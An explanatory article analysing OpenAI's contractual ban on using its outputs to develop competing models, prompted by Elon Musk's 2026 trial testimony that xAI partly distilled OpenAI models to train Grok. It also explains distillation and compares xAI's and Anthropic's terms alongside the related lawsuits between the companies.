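# OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models, and xAI's legal exposure after Musk's testimony about Grok

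## What did Musk say about Grok and OpenAI's models?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forbids its customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. He was describing distillation, which means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If xAI distilled OpenAI's models, it may have broken OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI may have a legal claim against it.

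### The parties and the trial

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and withdrew all support in 2020, according to The Sun Daily's *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026). OpenAI later created a for-profit arm and released ChatGPT. By the time of the trial, it was worth more than $850 billion, according to Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026). Musk launched xAI in 2023. It is now a unit of his rocket company, SpaceX, and has fewer users than OpenAI.

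Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and sued again in federal court, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. He alleged that OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman had won his donations by promising to build a nonprofit, then turned it into a business that made them rich. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists the two claims that reached trial: breach of charitable trust (misusing assets given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs elsewhere). The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who dismissed both claims on 18 May because Musk had filed them too late.

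Neither claim depended on how xAI had trained Grok, but xAI was relevant to OpenAI's defence. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, the defendants argued that Musk was really suing to gain an advantage for xAI, and that his claims should fail because he had engaged in the conduct he was criticising. Lawyers call the second argument "unclean hands".

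William Savitt, the lawyer for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, spent part of his cross-examination on Musk's own AI business, according to The Verge's live coverage of the hearing (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). Savitt asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source, and Musk said it had not, but would. Savitt also asked why Musk had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in the development of giant AI models without disclosing that he was about to incorporate xAI. Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed. He also agreed, when Savitt asked, that every company he runs is for-profit.

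Grok's training had already come up on 29 April. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt suggested that xAI had trained the chatbot on racist and sexist content, and Musk replied that reading such things does not make the reader racist or sexist. The judge then excluded the safety details of any specific product from the trial but allowed limited questions on the subject, since Musk himself had contrasted for-profit and nonprofit motives. A question about distillation did not break that limit, and it was useful to the defence because if Musk said yes, he would concede that his own for-profit company had drawn on the technology of the company he was suing.

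### How distillation works

In distillation, developers use the outputs of a large, already trained model to train another, usually smaller, model to behave similarly (Fortune, 2025).

Suppose a developer wants to make a chatbot better at school algebra. The developer first chooses prompts that cover the skill, perhaps several thousand equations such as "Solve 3x + 6 = 18." The developer then sends each prompt to the teacher model and saves its response, which for this equation might be "Subtract 6 from both sides, which gives 3x = 12. Divide by 3, so x = 4." A careful developer will then check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

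The last stage is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. The student receives the question and predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Where the student gave the teacher's next token a low probability, the training software adjusts the student's internal numbers to raise it. After enough examples, the student can solve equations that were not in the set and tends to lay out its steps as the teacher does. It may also pick up the teacher's mistakes.

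Distillation appeals to developers because they get thousands of worked answers without paying people to write them. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) calls these answers synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model. Distillation is a commercial threat to the teacher model's owner. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* explains that the leading companies owe much of their advantage to heavy spending on computing power, and that distillation lets others build models nearly as capable for much less money.

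**Text answers and full probabilities.** At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. In the algebra example, the teacher might give "Subtract" a probability of 70% as the first word and "Divide" 25%, because dividing everything by 3 first also works. All other words share the remaining 5%.

A developer who sees only the text knows that the answer began with "Subtract", and can train the student only towards that word. With the full probabilities, the developer can train the student to reproduce the 70/25/5 split. The student then learns from a single prompt that there is a second method and how much more likely the teacher is to use the first. If p(w) and q(w) are the teacher's and student's probabilities of a word w, training on text minimises −log q(w) for the one word the teacher produced, while training on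 probabilities minimises −Σ p(w) log q(w) over the whole vocabulary, so each prompt provides more information.

The teacher's owner can read these probabilities off its own system, but outsiders generally cannot. They use the model through a chat window or an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. They receive text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. An outsider could estimate the rest by asking the same question a hundred times and counting how many answers begin with "Subtract", but that multiplies the cost. If xAI distilled OpenAI's models from outside, it most likely trained on text.

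Much distillation takes place inside a single company, which trains a large, expensive model and then uses it to teach a smaller one that is cheaper to run. AIChief's *Elon Musk confirms xAI used OpenAI's models to train Grok*, which reproduces a report from The Verge, calls passing knowledge from a larger model to a smaller one a common industry practice. Distilling a rival's model involves the same technical steps, but the developer has to get the model's answers from the rival's product, usually as a customer who has accepted the rival's terms.

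**Training and grading.** A developer can also use a rival's model to grade the student's answers. Suppose the student answers the equation with "x = 8" and the rival's model marks it wrong. If the developer only records the mark, the rival's model has served as a test and the student doesn't change. But if the developer uses the marks in training, for instance by rewarding the student for answers that the rival's model approves, the student changes in response to the rival's outputs, even though it never copies a sentence from them. The same is true, more weakly, when a developer uses the rival's model to choose training examples. Later in his testimony, Musk used the word "validating", which can refer to any of these practices.

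### The exchange on 30 April

On Musk's third day on the stand, a lawyer asked him whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. According to TechCrunch, Musk answered that this was general practice among AI companies, and when the lawyer asked if that meant "yes", he said, "Partly." AI Law Wiki, relying on WIRED's report of the same day, names Savitt as the questioner and quotes Musk as saying "Partly" and "generally all the AI companies".

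Other outlets also reported that Musk gave a qualified yes. According to the German news agency dpa, in a report carried by The Sun Daily, Musk first tried to dodge the question and then, when pressed, replied "Partially." The Verge reported that he said it was "partly" true that xAI had used distillation to improve its models. The difference in wording may come from translation and doesn't change the meaning.

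The reports also differ on his first, evasive answer. The New York Times, as quoted by TechRound, has Musk saying "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", which is plainly about rivals. In dpa's wording, distillation is something "generally all the AI companies do". That could also cover companies distilling their own models, and nobody disputes that they do this. Whether the industry behaves as Musk described is separate from what he admitted about xAI.

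Some reports left out the word "partly". Reuters wrote that xAI "used OpenAI to train its own models", under a headline that named ChatGPT and Grok. TechCrunch likewise wrote in its headline that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI's models. Both are fair short descriptions of the admission, but they are firmer than Musk's answer. "Partly" might mean that some of Grok's training data came from OpenAI's models, or that xAI used them for only some versions of Grok. Or Musk might have been reluctantly saying yes, with reservations.

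Musk also said, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." Accounts differ on what prompted the remark. *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), a Reuters summary published by Aaj TV, presents it as his answer when asked why he had used OpenAI to train xAI's models if he thought OpenAI's model was a danger. AI Law Wiki instead treats it as part of his answer about distillation.

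The order matters because "validate" is the milder word. If Musk was explaining what he had meant by "partly", he may have been saying that xAI used OpenAI's models mainly to check Grok's work. If he was answering the question that Reuters describes, he was responding to a lawyer who had just said that xAI trained on OpenAI, and in the reported reply he did not dispute it. The Reuters version seems more reliable, since it includes the question as well as the answer and Reuters had reporters in Oakland. But Reuters paraphrased the question and could easily have changed "use" to "train" in doing so.

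For now, the quotations come from the notes of reporters, who agree on "partly" or a close equivalent but on little else word for word. The official transcript would settle the wording. The public cannot check the quotations against a broadcast, because the court's audio stream started on 4 May, after Musk had finished testifying, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). The court also prohibited recording the stream.

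Later that day, Musk was asked about his earlier claim that xAI would soon be far ahead of every company but Google. He ranked Anthropic first among the world's AI providers, followed by OpenAI, Google and the Chinese open-source models. He described xAI as much smaller, with a few hundred employees. Lopatto and Robertson also report that he called it the smallest of the AI players. He was playing down xAI's importance, but he still placed it in the same field as OpenAI, whose terms ban using its outputs to build competing models.

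### What the answer leaves open

Musk did not name any OpenAI model or product in his quoted answers. Reporters wrote variously of "OpenAI's models", "OpenAI technology" and ChatGPT. OpenAI has separate terms for individual users and for businesses, so it would matter whether xAI's staff typed questions into ChatGPT or sent them in bulk through the API.

Musk also did not say which versions of Grok were involved, or when. TechCrunch reports the question as being about Grok in general, while the New York Times reports that the lawyer asked whether xAI had "ever" distilled OpenAI's technology. Taken literally, that covers the whole period from the company's launch in 2023 to the day of the testimony. His answer could therefore refer to an early experiment that xAI abandoned or to a method it was still using.

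The amount is just as unclear. "Partly" could mean a few thousand answers that taught an early Grok how to format its replies, or millions of worked solutions behind its skill in mathematics or programming. In his answer, Musk did not give the number of prompts or the share of the training data, or say whether the material went into a model that xAI released.

xAI could have obtained the answers through its own OpenAI account, employees' personal accounts, or a contractor. It could also have trained on ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online, without using an account, though that is a strained reading of a "yes" to a question about distilling OpenAI's models. Who accepted OpenAI's terms depends on which route xAI used, and in the last case perhaps nobody at xAI did.

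Musk is not reported to have said that OpenAI gave permission. Semafor speculated that he may feel entitled to distil ChatGPT because he helped start OpenAI, which he says others stole, but he does not make that argument in the reported exchange.

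## What do OpenAI's terms forbid?

OpenAI's standard terms covered any account xAI used, unless xAI had special permission. Both the consumer and business terms ban using outputs to develop competing models, and both give the customer ownership of the outputs.

### The clause in its two forms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) covers ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. In the version that took effect on 1 January 2026, users may not "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI." "Output" means whatever the service returns in response to a user's input. The clause sets no minimum amount, so it applies even to a single paragraph. European users accept a separate document, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which contains the same ban.

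The business terms cover the API and the versions of ChatGPT OpenAI sells to organisations. The main document is now the Services Agreement, which took effect on 31 May 2025 according to a forum notice, *New OpenAI Services Agreement*. Under it, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", unless a "Permitted Exception" applies. They also may not permit their end users to do this. End users include anyone who uses an app the customer built on the API, so a company that sells a writing app can't knowingly let one of OpenAI's rivals collect training data through it.

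Both sets of terms stayed in place after Musk testified. OpenAI still had the January consumer terms on its website in late July 2026. The current Services Agreement also dates from 1 January 2026. In *OpenAI business terms*, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists only a trivial edit to the page header in May and no later version as of its last capture on 21 October. The competing-models clause also seems stable. It matches the May 2025 text word for word in OpenAI's edition of the agreement for US government customers, which was approved on 30 April 2026, the day Musk testified.

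Two other documents could change what a customer may do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products and override the main terms where they conflict, but they contain nothing about distillation or competing models. A business customer may have an order form, which takes precedence over the rest of the Services Agreement. If xAI had negotiated one that allowed it to train on Output, the standard clause would not prohibit that training.

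### Which version applies

Musk gave no dates for the distillation, so older versions of OpenAI's terms may matter. Under the Services Agreement, updates do not apply to disputes that arose before the update. If xAI trained an early Grok on OpenAI's outputs in 2023, OpenAI would most likely have to rely on that year's terms.

In March 2023, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* covered both ChatGPT and the API. Customers could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and there were no exceptions. By 28 August 2023, businesses had separate terms, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), which already contained the exceptions. The consumer clause stayed short, and its wording is the same in the terms of 11 December 2024 (OpenAI (2024)) and in 2026. OpenAI therefore had some form of the ban in place whenever xAI trained Grok. The differences between versions matter mostly in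 less direct cases.

One such case is training on other people's chats. The March 2023 clause referred to "output from the Services" in lower case, which could include answers anyone had obtained. The current clauses refer to "Output", which OpenAI defines as what its services return in response to the customer's own input. In the Services Agreement, OpenAI adds that responses generated for other users are not the customer's Output. A developer with an OpenAI account who trained on ChatGPT answers that strangers had posted online may therefore have broken the 2023 terms, but one who does so now has a good argument that the current clauses don't apply.

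The ban may also not cover training after the contract has ended. Suppose a company collects answers through the API in June 2025, closes its account in September and trains a chatbot on the saved answers in December. The Services Agreement lists the provisions that survive termination. The list includes payment and the limits on liability, but not the section that contains the competing-models clause. The company could argue that the ban ended when it closed its account.

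OpenAI could reply that the company was already using the answers to develop a competing model in June, when it gathered them for that purpose. This seems the better argument if the company planned the training from the start, since collecting data is a normal part of developing a model. OpenAI's reply is weaker if, for example, the company collected the answers for customer support and only later thought of training on them. The company's argument is weaker under the March 2023 terms, which also omit the restrictions from the list of surviving sections but make clear that the list is incomplete.

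### Related bans

Distillation can also break other parts of the terms, whether or not the student model competes with OpenAI.

**Automated extraction.** Individual users may not "Automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A script that enters 10,000 algebra questions into ChatGPT and saves the answers breaks this rule, even if the answers are used only in a school workbook. Typing the questions by hand does not break it, though few people would build a large training set that way.

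The API is different because it is meant for automated use. Business customers may not extract data "other than as permitted through the Services", so the ban does not cover ordinary API calls. The March 2023 terms made the same exception, banning scraping and other automated collection "except as permitted through the API". If xAI used the API in the normal way, OpenAI would probably have to rely on the competing-models clause. If xAI ran scripts on ChatGPT accounts, that would be a second breach, which is simpler to define because it does not depend on what "compete" means.

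**Reverse engineering.** OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users from trying to discover the source code or "underlying components" of its services, including its models. The business terms also forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks" but don't define them. Researchers use "model extraction" for attacks in which an outsider sends a model many questions and uses the answers to recover its internal numbers or build a working imitation.

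Distillation roughly produces an imitation of the original model, so OpenAI could argue that distilling its model is an extraction attack. But that phrase appears in a list that ends with attempts to "otherwise" discover source code or underlying components, which suggests that OpenAI meant attacks that expose how its system is built. A student model has its own internal numbers, and its developer can train it without learning the teacher's. The argument from the list seems stronger for ordinary distillation from text than for questions designed to recover part of the model itself. Both sets of terms also limit the ban where applicable law protects reverse engineering.

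**Rate limits.** OpenAI limits how much an account can use its services in a given time. A developer who needs millions of answers might open a hundred accounts and divide the questions among them. Consumers may not circumvent these limits. For business customers, the Services Agreement lists the same restriction, which was not on the list in OpenAI's older *Business Terms*. The Services Agreement also forbids customers from configuring the service to avoid "Usage Limits", such as caps on messages, tokens or users. Both versions of the business terms prohibit trading in API keys, the codes that give software access to an account. Musk's reported answers don't address whether xAI did any of these things.

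### The exceptions, tested on three cases

The business terms contain two exceptions. Customers may use Output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they do not distribute the models or sell them to third parties. OpenAI's examples are classifiers, which sort items into categories such as urgent and routine emails, and embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Customers may also use Output to fine-tune or customise models that OpenAI provides for this purpose.

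The consumer terms have no such exceptions, so an individual who builds a classifier from ChatGPT's answers has to argue that the classifier does not compete with OpenAI.

Suppose a company uses OpenAI's API to label 50,000 emails as spam or not spam, trains a small classifier on the labels, and runs it on its own mail server. The business terms allow this under an exception for models that sort data and stay inside the company. If the company sells the filter to other firms, it loses the exception, but the clause forbids the filter only if it competes with OpenAI's products. OpenAI could argue that it does, because customers already pay to sort emails with its API, while the company could argue that it sells email security, which is a different product.

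The clause forbids a developer from training its own model on OpenAI's answers to a wide range of questions and offering it to the public as a general assistant, because the model does the same job as ChatGPT and is not mainly a classifier. The developer could lawfully offer a similar chatbot by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's models through OpenAI's service, but it would have to keep paying OpenAI to run it. Grok is a general chatbot that xAI trains itself, so neither exception would apply if xAI trained it on Output from a business account.

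A developer benchmarks its model by giving it and OpenAI's model the same 500 exam questions and comparing the scores. It doesn't train on any of the answers. Neither exception covers testing, so whether the developer has broken the terms depends on what it does with the result. Publishing the scores doesn't seem to count as developing a model. But if the developer sees that OpenAI's model is better at geometry and adds geometry problems to its own training data, it has used the comparison to improve a competing model. Musk's word "validate" is therefore not enough to show whether xAI kept to the terms.

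### What "develop" and "compete" could mean

OpenAI's clause uses the verb "develop", which is broader than "train". Engineers would normally count collecting data, writing code, training and testing as developing a model. On that reading, a developer may break the clause by using an OpenAI model to grade its own model's answers, even if it never trains on the grades.

Under the same reading, the clause would also forbid many uses that have nothing to do with distillation. Suppose an engineer at xAI asks ChatGPT why a training script keeps crashing and pastes the suggested fix into the script. The fix is Output, and the engineer has used it to develop Grok, so the clause, taken literally, forbids this. It would also forbid a rival's staff from using ChatGPT to summarise a research paper for their next model. xAI could argue that OpenAI can't have meant a ban this broad, and that "develop"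 should mean something closer to training on Output. That argument would help xAI only if its use of OpenAI's models stopped at testing or minor assistance, because training Grok on OpenAI's answers counts as developing it under either reading.

"Compete" is even less clear, and OpenAI doesn't define it. The consumer terms cover models that compete with OpenAI as a company, while the business terms cover models that compete with its products and services, which gives a court something more concrete to compare.

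That comparison changes as OpenAI adds products. Its service terms of November 2026 include synthetic voices, website building, healthcare and personal finance. A startup might have trained a personal finance model on Output before OpenAI had such a product. The clause does not state whether the relevant products are those OpenAI sold when the startup collected the Output, trained the model or released it. It also does not state how similar the products must be. For example, a museum's AI guide can answer questions about paintings, as ChatGPT can, but few museums would consider themselves OpenAI's competitors.

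A developer might argue that an unreleased research model competes with nobody because it has no users. OpenAI could point to the exception for classifiers, which applies only to models that the customer does not distribute. That exception would be unnecessary if an undistributed model could never compete. The developer could respond that companies often include exceptions merely to reassure customers. OpenAI has the stronger argument if the research model leads to a product, because the developer has then also used Output to develop the product.

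Most of this uncertainty does not apply to Grok. xAI offers it to the public as a chatbot and to businesses through an API, as OpenAI does with its own models, so xAI would have trouble arguing that Grok does not compete under either version of the clause. It could more easily dispute what "develop" means and whether the material it used was Output at all.

### Who owns Output?

Under both sets of terms, the customer owns the Output, and OpenAI transfers to the customer all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in it. The customer can publish or sell the answers, subject to the rest of the terms. However, OpenAI keeps its rights in ChatGPT's spoken replies and allows only non-commercial use of them.

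The words "if any" matter because OpenAI may have had little to transfer. US copyright law protects works by human authors, and a model's answer may not have a human author. Whether or not the answer is copyrighted, OpenAI has given up its claim to own it but still forbids the customer from using it to develop a competing model.

These two positions are compatible. A photographer can sell a client all rights in a picture and have the client promise not to use it to advertise a rival studio. If the client breaks the promise, the photographer can sue for breach of contract, but not for copying the picture, because the client now owns it. If the client gives the picture to a friend who uses it to advertise the rival studio, the friend isn't bound by the client's promise.

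OpenAI is in a similar position. It has kept its rights in the models and the service, but it can restrict what customers do with the outputs because those customers agreed to its terms. It therefore has to show that xAI, or somebody acting for xAI, accepted those terms. It also has to persuade a court to enforce a contract that restricts the use of text OpenAI doesn't own, which raises the problem of preemption.

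OpenAI's position on ownership was stronger in March 2023, when its terms assigned its rights in Output to the customer "Subject to your compliance with these Terms". It could argue that a customer who trained a competing model never became the owner, so any copyright stayed with OpenAI. The customer could reply that the rights transferred as soon as the output appeared, before any training, and that a later breach did not reverse the transfer. By December 2024 OpenAI had removed the condition from the consumer terms, and the Services Agreement does not include it either. OpenAI could rely on the old wording only for outputs from xAI's early period, and only if those outputs were protected by copyright.

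### xAI's and Anthropic's terms

xAI imposes a similar ban on its own customers. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the consumer terms in force when Musk testified, users could not use Grok or its Output to "develop models or services that compete with xAI". The terms also banned "distilling" by name, which OpenAI's clause does not. Yet users kept ownership of their Output, so xAI's terms combined ownership and restriction much as OpenAI's do.

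xAI has since rewritten these terms. In the version of 27 October 2026, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the contracting company is SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI. The consumer terms no longer list the ban on competing models and refer users to a separate acceptable use policy.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, which carry the same date, are stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. They give customers ownership of Output "in perpetuity", but forbid them to train any AI system on it, even one that does not compete with Grok, unless their order form allows this. A customer that used Grok's labels to train an internal spam filter would break these terms, although OpenAI permits the same use of its own outputs. However, SpaceXSI wrote "train" where OpenAI wrote "develop", so this ban does not cover benchmark runs.

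xAI's own terms would make it awkward for xAI to call OpenAI's clause unusual or unreasonable. They don't prove that xAI broke OpenAI's terms, and a court could still refuse to enforce either company's ban.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts competing products as well as competing models. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including to train competing models, without Anthropic's approval. A rival that used Claude to write the payment page for its chatbot could break this rule, even if it didn't use Claude to develop the chatbot's model. OpenAI's clause covers only models, so using ChatGPT for the same page would not break it. Anthropic also forbids customers from helping anyone else build a competing product or service with Claude.

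Anthropic restricts the purpose for which customers access Claude, while OpenAI restricts what they do with Output. A company that collected Claude's answers for customer support and later trained a rival model on them could argue that it had not accessed Claude to build a competitor. That argument would be harder to make under OpenAI's wording. Anthropic also still assigns outputs to customers subject to their compliance with its terms, as OpenAI did in March 2023.

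The three cases come out differently under each company's main restriction:

| Terms | Internal spam filter | Public chatbot | Benchmark run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Unclear if it guides development |
| OpenAI, business | Allowed | Forbidden, unless it is a fine-tuned OpenAI model on OpenAI's service | Unclear if it guides development |
| SpaceXSI, enterprise | Forbidden unless the order form allows it | Forbidden unless the order form allows it | Outside the training ban |
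| Anthropic, commercial | Probably allowed | Forbidden unless Anthropic approves | Unclear if it guides development |

Anthropic's terms also guard against arguments about unclear wording by providing that neither party counts as the drafter. California courts can read a contract against the party that wrote it if other methods leave its meaning uncertain. OpenAI's consumer terms and Services Agreement, both governed by California law for US customers, have no similar provision. If a case depended on whether "develop" includes testing, xAI could ask the court to adopt the narrower meaning.

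## How did OpenAI respond, and has it taken legal action?

OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to Musk's admission or taken legal action over it. TechCrunch had received no reply from OpenAI when it published *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*. A brief search of the web and the news on 6 December 2026 found no later statement from OpenAI, and no lawsuit, arbitration, demand letter or account closure over distillation by xAI.

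OpenAI very probably hasn't sued, because a lawsuit would be public and reporters follow disputes between these two companies closely. The search is weaker evidence about steps OpenAI could have taken privately. Arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a judge, often leaves no public record. A demand letter is also private unless someone releases it, and OpenAI could have closed xAI's accounts in May without announcing it.

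SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors in August 2026 that it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, according to Swift (2026) in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*. Swift's summary of the disclosure mentions content moderation, privacy, sexualised deepfakes from Grok and patents, but not distillation. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI had made no claim, since companies can leave out disputes too small to matter to investors.

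OpenAI and Musk's companies were already fighting several other cases when Musk testified. Those cases affect what OpenAI could gain or lose by suing xAI, though none is about distillation.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, less than three weeks after he testified about Grok. According to Fortune (2026), the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. In effect, they decided that more than three years before he sued, he already knew enough to do so, or should have.

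The jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but Local News Matters reports that she accepted the verdict immediately. Musk had also accused Microsoft, a longtime investor, of helping OpenAI breach the charitable trust. That claim failed too, because it depended on the claim against OpenAI.

Distillation played no part in the result. According to The Decoder's (2026) description of the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the deadline. They did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so they never reached the "unclean hands" defence, where xAI's use of OpenAI's models would have been most relevant.

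OpenAI's lawyers made xAI part of their case from the start. "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor," Savitt told the jury in his opening argument, according to Time (2026). They may have returned to the distillation admission in closing, but the admission had little bearing on when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans.

The verdict therefore doesn't settle any issue in a future case about Grok. Courts generally stop people from reopening an issue only if an earlier court actually decided it. OpenAI could still quote Musk's testimony against xAI, which would be free to argue that it did nothing wrong.

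Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In a statement quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, he complained that the judge and jury had decided the case "just on a calendar technicality". Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would have a hard time on appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and when someone knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact. The searches found no notice of appeal.

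OpenAI countersued Musk in the same case in April 2025, accusing him of fraudulent business practices under California law. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). OpenAI alleged that Musk had tried to harm it by publicly attacking it, suing it and making "a sham bid" for its assets.

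The status of the counterclaims since the verdict is unclear. They may affect the timing of any appeal, because a losing party usually can't appeal until the court has resolved every claim in the case. They concern Musk's campaign against OpenAI, not how xAI trained Grok, so winning them would not give OpenAI a remedy for distillation.

### xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI

In September 2025, seven months before Musk's testimony, xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly taking its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including Grok's source code.

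The main figure in xAI's suit against OpenAI was Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. xAI alleged that Li accepted a job offer from OpenAI, downloaded xAI source code and then tried to hide what he had done. It also alleged that, the day before the download, an OpenAI recruiter had sent him a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage site. xAI had sued Li separately in August 2025, and a court blocked him from sharing xAI's technology with OpenAI.

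In its answer of 2 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) denied asking Li for the code or receiving it. It pointed out that Li never joined the company, which xAI accepted. According to OpenAI, the recruiter's link led to a standard portal that held documents about pay and benefits and did not let Li upload files. OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails in the answer to support this account.

xAI also accused a second engineer of copying source code to a personal laptop before he left for OpenAI. OpenAI replied that xAI had not even alleged that OpenAI encouraged the copying or received the files. It added that it requires new employees to agree not to bring in a former employer's confidential information.

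In its answer, OpenAI also called the suit part of Musk's "ongoing harassment" and argued that xAI wanted to frighten employees out of leaving. It noted that xAI's founders had come from competitors, including OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had cited eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, which could suggest a plan by OpenAI, but people also leave a company together because they are unhappy there.

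xAI then asked for a six-month pause to gather more evidence. Lin refused on 9 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), because xAI should have investigated the facts properly before it sued. xAI filed a new complaint that month. It now concentrated on Li and alleged that OpenAI had encouraged him to discuss his work at xAI.

On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again unless an appeals court revives them. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she considered another attempt "futile". In her view, xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any.

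Lin gave two further reasons, according to press accounts of the order. First, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that xAI had relied on routine parts of hiring, such as asking Li about past projects to see where he would fit. Lin was concerned that if such questions were enough, an employer could be liable whenever it asked a candidate about earlier work.

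The other reason was that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that Lin found this is not misappropriation under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law on which xAI relied. On Lin's reasoning, if a job candidate volunteers a former employer's secret in an interview, and the interviewer neither asked for it nor uses it, the interviewer's company has done nothing wrong, though the candidate may have.

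The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI could win a case about distillation, because Lin was applying trade-secret law and OpenAI's most obvious claim would be for breach of contract. But OpenAI would likewise have to connect the conduct to the company it sued. If a contractor collected ChatGPT's answers and sold them to xAI, for instance, OpenAI would have to show what xAI knew and whether the contractor was acting on xAI's behalf.

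On 13 July, xAI filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, arguing that the suit "should never have been filed".

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. The Defend Trade Secrets Act makes an exception for claims brought in bad faith, so to recover its fees, OpenAI has to show more than that xAI's case was weak. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026), OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage its own employees from joining a rival, not to protect real secrets.

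Two searches found no ruling on the fees. Lin may be waiting for the appeal, since OpenAI would lose its basis for claiming fees if the Ninth Circuit revived the case. The money matters little to companies of this size, but a finding of bad faith would matter more because OpenAI could cite it whenever one of Musk's companies sued again.

OpenAI's answer in this case did not include a counterclaim, and it could not have relied on Musk's admission, which came almost seven months later. After the testimony, OpenAI could have asked Lin for permission to add a claim about distillation, but this would have made little sense while it was trying to have the whole case dismissed. It isn't clear that OpenAI lost anything by waiting, because federal rules require a defendant to raise a counterclaim only if it arises from the same events as the plaintiff's claim, and the way xAI trained Grok has little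 to do with the engineers who left for OpenAI.

### The Texas antitrust suit

xAI and X Corp., which runs Musk's social network X, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas on 25 August 2025. They allege that Apple broke antitrust law by building ChatGPT into its devices under a deal it announced with OpenAI in June 2024. One of their complaints is that the deal deprives Grok of training data.

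Musk's admission could help OpenAI here. If xAI argues that it could not get the data it needed, OpenAI can reply that xAI found another source in OpenAI's own models. xAI could answer that distilled answers cannot replace conversations with millions of iPhone users, which show what people ask for. OpenAI would be using the admission only as a defence, so it would not recover any money for the distillation.

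In a motion of 2 February 2026 in the Texas case, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying documents by having staff use messaging apps that automatically delete messages. OpenAI relied on a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025.

According to his statement, senior leaders at xAI discussed business almost only on Signal, a messaging app with disappearing messages. He communicated with Musk only through Signal and XChat, X's messaging service, and Musk set the messages to disappear within a week. Some of the messages were about how well Grok performed compared with OpenAI's products. He did not recall any instruction from xAI to preserve documents for the lawsuits then under way.

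The statement is limited as evidence because the former officer now works for OpenAI and describes only about four months in 2025. OpenAI's motion also presents one side of a dispute. xAI had denied OpenAI's formal request to admit the practice, saying it was not aware of any such messages. OpenAI responded that deleted messages would naturally be hard to find.

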